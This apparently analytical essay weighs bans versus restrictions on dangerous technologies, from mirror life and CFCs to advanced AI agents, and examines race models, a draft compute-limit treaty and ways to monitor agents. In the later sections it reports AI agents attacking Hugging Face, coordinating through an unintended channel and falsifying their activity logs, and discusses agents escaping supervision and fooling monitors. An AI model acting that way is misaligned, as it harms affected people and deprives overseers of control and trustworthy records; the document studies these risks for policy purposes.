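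Adamala and colleagues considered using the safeguard that biologists had adopted at Asilomar, which would mean designing mirror bacteria to depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, so that the bacteria would die outside the laboratory. They rejected this because evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and because it would be "comparatively straightforward" to engineer a contained mirror bacterium to live without it. Other people could also copy the method for making the bacteria and leave the safeguard out.

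The weakened bacteria of 1975 were just as open to conversion, since a researcher could have put the same DNA into a hardier strain. The decisions differ because converting a mirror bacterium could do far more harm, and a ban on mirror bacteria would give up less research. Removing the safeguard in 1975 would have left most researchers with an ordinary gut bacterium carrying an extra gene, but removing it from a mirror bacterium might lead to a global catastrophe. There was also no other way to do the research in 1975, whereas chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

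The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that chemical methods could produce enough of them for medicine, and that mirror life itself offers few benefits beyond "satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". In a brief published by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

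Most of the debate since then has been about how close researchers should come to making a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues would forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They would put no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine, and would let most work on ordinary synthetic cells continue.

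The hardest case is a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs much more cheaply than chemists can, but it could also supply the proteins for a mirror cell. At a September 2025 workshop, even Ellington suggested that it might be a red line, because it could lead to a self-copying mixture of molecules that somebody could then enclose in a membrane. The proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), also record the view that large technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

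Slides from the National Academies workshop compare the field to a slippery slope and propose setting barriers on it in stages. Researchers would work freely until they reached a barrier, then stop while scientists and society decided whether to move it. According to the slides, similar barriers in human gene editing allowed treatments for sickle cell disease. The earliest barrier they suggest is making an ordinary ribosome from scratch. Stopping there would prevent any further progress towards mirror life, but it would also block useful research unrelated to it.

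Others want a line that is simple enough to apply. In *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the sociologist John Evans and four co-authors ask for a "clear, practicable" line. Gérard Escher also preferred narrow red lines to broad global frameworks at a Geneva panel, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Some chemists who make mirror molecules would wait to set legal limits until somebody builds an ordinary living cell from its parts, since a mirror cell would be much harder to build.

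Waiting is risky if the permitted work keeps making the last step easier. In March 2026, the UN advisory board warned that continued progress could increase "the range of actors" able to attempt a mirror organism (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The usual estimate is that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, but Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work.

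So far, policy on mirror life consists mostly of researchers and funders declining to do or support the work. Several American funders have ruled out paying for attempts to create it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. As of February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed one. It is encouraging that nobody is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, but there is little temptation to try yet because nobody could succeed.

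### Comparing the five cases

The table compares the cases on five points that could affect the choice between a ban and a restriction. The entries for nanomachines and mirror life are forecasts.

| Case | Could people reverse the harm? | Could they separate out the danger? | Did substitutes exist? | Was the permitted version easy to convert? | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
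| Recombinant DNA: restricted | Unknown at the time | Largely, with weakened bacteria | No | Yes, by changing the strain | Hardly |
| Biological weapons: banned, with defensive research allowed | Not the deaths | Only by purpose and quantity | Yes, other weapons | Yes | Hardly |
| CFCs: phased out, with exemptions | Yes, over decades | Yes, with other chemicals | Some at first, most later | Yes, but exempt amounts were small | Yes, from air samples |
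| Nanomachines: no binding policy | Probably not | Yes, if the nanofactory works | On paper | With difficulty | Unknown |
| Mirror life: ban proposed, with molecules allowed | Probably not | Yes, by making molecules without cells | Yes, chemical synthesis | Not yet for molecules; easily for contained bacteria | Partly |

Reversibility only partly explains why some technologies were banned and others restricted. Governments phased out CFCs although the ozone layer could recover, and biologists resumed work with recombinant DNA even though nobody could have recalled a bacterium once it spread. Irreversible harm seems to matter most when people also think it is likely and have little to gain from taking the risk.

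The availability of substitutes explains more about which technologies were banned. People gave up CFCs as other chemicals replaced them, and the United States gave up biological weapons when it had other weapons. Scientists are willing to give up mirror bacteria because chemists can make the useful molecules without them. Recombinant DNA had no substitute, and biologists went back to it within a year. In the three-policy model, a good substitute keeps $r$ close to 1, so giving up the dangerous version loses little.

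Whether a danger can be separated from the rest of a field affects how much people ban. Every ban in the table, actual or proposed, covers something narrower than a field of science. Governments banned CFCs but not refrigeration, and germ weapons but not microbiology. This supports Kurzweil's position more than Joy's. But Joy was right that a narrow ban can leave in place the means to break it, as Biopreparat showed.

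Biologists chose a restriction in 1975 even though the permitted organisms were easy to convert, because they expected a converted organism to do limited harm in most cases. Easy conversion was one of the main reasons for rejecting contained mirror bacteria, since a single conversion could be enough for a disaster. If every capable long-term planner would escape, an AI predictor is closer to the contained mirror bacterium in this respect. But it is also far more useful than a mirror bacterium, so giving it up is much harder to justify.

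The CFC phase-out was easier to sustain because cheating could be detected, but a ban can be adopted without that, as governments banned biological weapons with almost no way to check compliance. For mirror life, Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of mirror-image DNA components. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) also reports a possible way to detect the organisms themselves. Monitoring the earlier steps matters more, because detecting an organism after its release would be too late if nobody can remove it.

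The cases therefore suggest banning only the specific technology that nobody can make safe, and only if something else provides most of its benefits. Related work would be permitted under rules that get stricter the closer it comes to the banned technology. Where there is no substitute and the danger is uncertain, the cases suggest a short pause followed by provisional restrictions.

Five chosen cases can't prove that this rule is right, or even that people usually follow it. They are famous because people showed restraint or at least debated it. A list that included nuclear weapons, leaded petrol and coal would look very different. Two of the five technologies don't exist, so nobody knows how a policy on them would turn out. The cases also influenced one another. Joy cited the renunciation of biological weapons, and biologists discussing mirror life have referred to Asilomar.

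With so few cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose each case had ended in either a ban or a restriction, and somebody tossed a coin to fill in each of the five yes-or-no properties for each case. The chance that a given property would match all five outcomes, or be the exact opposite of all five, is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the five properties would do so is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.28.$$

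So even if none of the properties mattered, some rule based on a single property would fit every case by chance more than a quarter of the time. No such rule fits the real cases perfectly. Substitutes and low value also tend to go together, so we can't tell from five cases which of them made people willing to stop.

### What AI writers take from these cases

People who want to stop or slow AI often cite cases like these against the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training gave human cloning and changes to the human germline as examples of research that society had halted. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many more, including the Asilomar rules and biological weapons. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) concludes from such examples that "'inevitable' is a choice, not a physical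 law".

That much is fair, since one real case of restraint refutes the claim that restraint is impossible, but it doesn't show that restraint is likely for AI. Sharpe accepts that the analogies are imperfect, and a summary posted below the essay lists verification and incentives as the main difficulties.

AI companies have more to lose from a ban than DuPont did. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could also sell the substitutes, often to the same customers. Capable general models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sharpe puts spending on AI development in 2025 at hundreds of billions of dollars. Mirror bacteria have no customers, but Noema reports that John Glass, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, can imagine a drug company promising to keep them safely contained. If a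 company might make that promise about a product that doesn't exist, restraint will be much harder for AI agents, which companies already sell.

CFCs are still the most useful precedent on commercial value, because they were the only one of the five already in use in homes around the world. Their history suggests that companies will give up a profitable product if they can sell something else that does the same job, such as a new refrigerant that keeps food just as cold. A non-agentic predictor would not replace an agent in this way, because customers would have to do the agent's work themselves. The closest substitute would be a safe agent that does the same work, but nobody can build one if the whole class is uncontrollable.

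CFCs are also easier to define than superintelligence. A chemist can identify a CFC from its formula, while the American and British bills define superintelligence in quite different ways. A living mirror cell is clearly mirror life, but a mirror ribosome is a borderline case. AI has similar borderline cases, but companies are already working on them.

AI developers might have a reason for restraint that polluters lack. In a comment on Sharpe's essay, Matthew Barnett points out that a factory can dump its waste on people downstream, whereas an AI developer would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. He concludes that companies continue because they judge the risk worth taking, not because competition traps them. This probably explains part of their behaviour, but competition matters too, since a company that stops alone removes only part of the risk.

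Carl Shulman, replying to the same essay, supports agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. For similar reasons, Shulman opposes an early American pause in AI without an international agreement. Nixon could give up biological weapons unilaterally because the United States had other ways to deter an attack. A government that expected advanced AI to determine who holds military power would not think it had such an alternative.

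## Whether a ban or a restriction can be enforced

People who share Shulman's objection to a unilateral pause often add that each country would gain by cheating even if all would be better off stopping. Two recent papers use game theory to work out when that is true and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

### When a self-interested state would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could each build superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses, where pausing means going ahead only with full precautions. Racing makes a state more likely to win. But if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system, which harms both states equally. This figure is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers.

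Suppose two evenly matched states each value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −2. If the other state pauses, pausing is worth 0.50 and racing 0.45, so a self-interested state pauses. If the other state races, pausing is worth −0.06 and racing 0.13, so it races too, even though both states would be better off if both paused.

The outcome also depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be and on how far ahead one of them is. In the last column of the table, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The names in brackets come from the paper.

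| Feared cost of catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | States are level | One state is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust (Trust) | The leader pauses and the laggard races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

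A state that is well ahead will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take risks. A state that is far behind has hardly any chance of winning unless it rushes, so it may race even when the leader has stopped.

So pausing can be in a state's own interest, especially if it would lose less by coming second. If the loser of a safe race still got 30 per cent of what the winner got, evenly matched states could agree to pause once they put the harm from a catastrophe above 0.8, instead of 1.6.

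In this simple model, each state decides once, as if it were a single person, and cannot choose to continue more carefully. The decision depends on how much harm leaders fear, which Roussel and colleagues think is increasing. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump has since revoked.

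### When rivals deploy at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at a later stage, when the race is already under way and each side expects the other to deploy if it waits. Let $V$ be the value of winning, $I$ the cost of deploying, $\pi$ the chance that the system stays under control, and $D$ the loss that each side suffers if it doesn't. If the winner takes everything, the two choices are worth

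$$\text{deploy first: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad \text{follow: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better than following whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$. Rivals therefore deploy at an expected loss when

$$I < \pi V < I+(1-\pi)D.$$

Suppose winning is worth 10, deploying costs 1, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of keeping control is 85 per cent. Then $\pi V$ is 8.5, which is between 1 and 16. Deploying first is worth −7.5 and following is worth −15, so each side tries to go first. If each side would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the values become −22.5 and −30. Deploying first is still better by 7.5, so making the catastrophe worse does not deter either side.

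The danger of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a government thinks its own system has an 85 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. In the original example, following is then worth −25, and deploying first is better by 17.5. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason this government has to deploy before its less careful rival.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable disaster, would probably not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimate of $D$. But a disaster could also lower their estimate of $\pi$, the chance of keeping control. In the example, nobody would gain by deploying first if $\pi$ were below 10 per cent. An incident like the one at Hugging Face might therefore matter more for what it shows about control than for the harm it does.

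Tan's result also depends on comparing deploying first with following. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −7.5. Roussel and colleagues allow for that outcome and Tan mostly doesn't, which explains much of their disagreement. Tan accepts that a leader could safely wait if reliable monitoring showed its rival was far behind, but expects a sprint once either side is close to deploying.

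Tan suggests sharing the prize to prevent the sprint. In the example, promising the loser about 48 per cent of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before the expected benefits outweighed the expected losses to both sides. But it would be hard to make the owner of a superintelligence keep that promise.

### If both sides are certain that control will fail

If both sides accept that loss of control is certain, the race ends in both models. In Tan's, $\pi$ is then 0, so deploying first is worse than following (−101 against −100), however large the prize. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing can no longer produce a safe win, so each state pauses whatever the other does.

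Tan's rivals race again if losing control is only nearly certain and the prize is large enough. With a 1 per cent chance of keeping control, the prize must be worth more than 100 times the cost of deploying. For a prize of 200, deploying first is worth −98, which is better than the −99 from following.

Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar jump. If racing carries a 99 per cent risk of catastrophe, two evenly matched states can still end up racing unless each thinks a catastrophe would be about 100 times as bad as winning would be good. This is partly because the model assumes that taking more risk makes a state faster. At 99 per cent, a state that paused would have about one chance in 20,000 of beating a rival that raced, so pausing alone would barely reduce the danger. Pausing together would also be stable, but only if each state trusted the other to pause.

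Evidence that these AI systems cannot be controlled would be enough to sustain a ban only if it convinced both governments almost completely. A leader who thinks their own engineers have a 1 per cent chance of controlling such a system may still have a reason to race to build one. The evidence is unlikely to be that strong, so a ban would need some way to catch cheats.

A restriction would need enforcement even if everybody were certain that unrestricted agents could not be controlled. That certainty would give nobody a reason to stop competing over restricted systems, and the state with the best predictors would also be closest to having a capable agent.

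### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how states that don't trust each other might enforce a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto its decisions.

The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause would apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, developers could use only approved methods, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and give written permission. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ operations.

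To enforce these limits, inspectors would track chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to perform $10^{24}$. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the most advanced machines for printing them.

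The draft also restricts research, because better methods would gradually defeat any limit on computing. By the estimate it uses, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what now takes about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$. The restrictions cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

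Ideas are much harder to track than chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. That might work for the leading AI companies, which the draft estimates have about 5,000 technical researchers. The draft acknowledges that it would work less well for a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers.

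A country suspected of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If its explanation was not satisfactory, the other members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or destroy another country's AI facilities, even if that country had never signed the agreement.

The threat of attack might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. The draft's rules on surprise inspections are also weak where they matter most, because each inspection needs the consent of every member of the governing council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies on their intelligence agencies to make up for this. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to decide whether to restart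 its own programme on suspicion alone.

### How much a cheat could hide

The second column of the table gives the draft's estimates of how easily governments could find a secret group of chips. The third shows how soon those chips would reach the banned level, based on the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| H100s in one place | Could governments find them? | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations |
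|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps only with difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | No need, since they are allowed | 2 years |

A country could hide enough chips to break the limit, but perhaps not enough to build anything dangerous. A run of $10^{27}$ operations, the most that Aguirre would allow, would take 1,000 hidden H100s about 32 years. The low limit leaves a wide margin for undetected cheating, but that margin depends on the research ban. If methods kept improving at the rate the draft assumes, after five years the same chips could get the same result in about seven weeks.

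Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing model is used for. With 2025 methods, for example, inspectors could connect chips with slow cables that let people run models but not train large ones. According to the draft, the models that existed in August 2025 were probably not good enough at research for their use to matter much.

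That judgement is now out of date. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. A country could stop training new models and still use thousands of copies of an existing one to look for better training methods. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as count chips, so a ban is harder to verify than it was when the draft appeared.

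### Inspecting what a system does

A restriction on agents depends on this kind of monitoring from the start, because a permitted model and a forbidden agent may run on the same chips and take the same amount of computation to train. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that much of an agent's ability to plan comes from computing done while it runs, as when it searches through many plans before choosing one. A limit on training computation would not cover this computing. Limiting computation at run time is also difficult, because agents can save results for later or pass them to other agents.

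Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If agents have a long safety record with sequences of up to 99 actions, regulators could allow 100. After the hundredth action, the agent would have to stop or continue under human supervision. Developers would give regulators a list of the actions the agent can take, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

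People can count actions under this rule without understanding how the agent works. But they first have to agree on what counts as an action, since a single command might start a program that sends a thousand payments. Good behavior in short sequences may also be weak evidence of good behavior in slightly longer ones, because an agent that needs 20 steps to escape supervision could behave perfectly in every 19-step trial.

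Several agents can also divide a long task between them. Osogami would count their actions together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate without planning to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been a difficult case, because they found one another through a service that OpenAI had not meant them to use for messages. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut themselves down at the limit. But some agents falsified their activity records in the July incident, so inspectors would need a separate count.

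*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and limiting agency inside the model. It breaks agency down into how firmly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. For each property, researchers would train a probe, a simple program that estimates the property from the model's internal activity. They could then alter that activity to strengthen or weaken the property. Regulators could set different limits for different industries, and a maximum for all systems.

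A deceptive agent might find it harder to fool a probe than to behave well in front of an inspector. But nobody has yet shown that probes can measure agency. Boddy and Joseph are adapting a method that other researchers used to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user, such as age and education. Inspectors would also need access to the model's internal workings, which companies guard closely and governments would hesitate to show a rival.

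Even an accurate probe could miss the danger, because a predictor might score very low on all three properties while a short program uses it to pursue a goal. Anyone who controls the model could also use the same sliders to increase its agency.

Inspectors have a harder job under a restriction on what agents may do than under a ban on large training runs. Large data centres take months to build and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can often find them. But a developer can change an agent's limits in minutes without changing anything outside the computer.

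### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anybody can download and run the models. Once people have copies, no government can recall them all. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best downloadable model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

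Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

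If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, governments might therefore have between three and ten months before somebody released a comparable one. After that, a ban could stop further training but not remove the model from circulation. The draft agreement would leave existing models in circulation and limit only how much further people may train them. Its limit on chips would not stop people from running these models, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each.

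Released weights make a restriction even harder to enforce than a ban, because anyone who downloads a model can remove any limit on how long it acts alone. Either policy would have to stop developers from releasing models well before those models reached the forbidden level. The US government seems unwilling to stop such releases for now. Mozilla reports that Washington recently "debated a ban and declined it", apparently referring to downloadable models.

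### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump is open to some rules but not to anything like the draft agreement. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). The new Democratic Congress may want stricter laws at home, but only the president can negotiate a treaty.

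Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this describes a race in which the loser gets nothing. A leader who believes that will pause only if they also think a catastrophe would do very great harm, and Trump has given little sign of thinking so. The condition about China is more encouraging because it allows for limits that bind both countries.

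It is less clear what China's government would accept. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote cooperation and common rules, not to halt development. A freeze would require China to give up less of a lead than the United States, but it could also keep China from catching up. The draft estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By Raschka's measure, the gap between the two countries' best models available to the public is now about half that, which makes an American pause without China harder to defend.

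In their one relevant agreement, the two governments affirmed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either government to admit inspectors or give up a technology it wanted, whereas a ban on capable agents would require them to do both.
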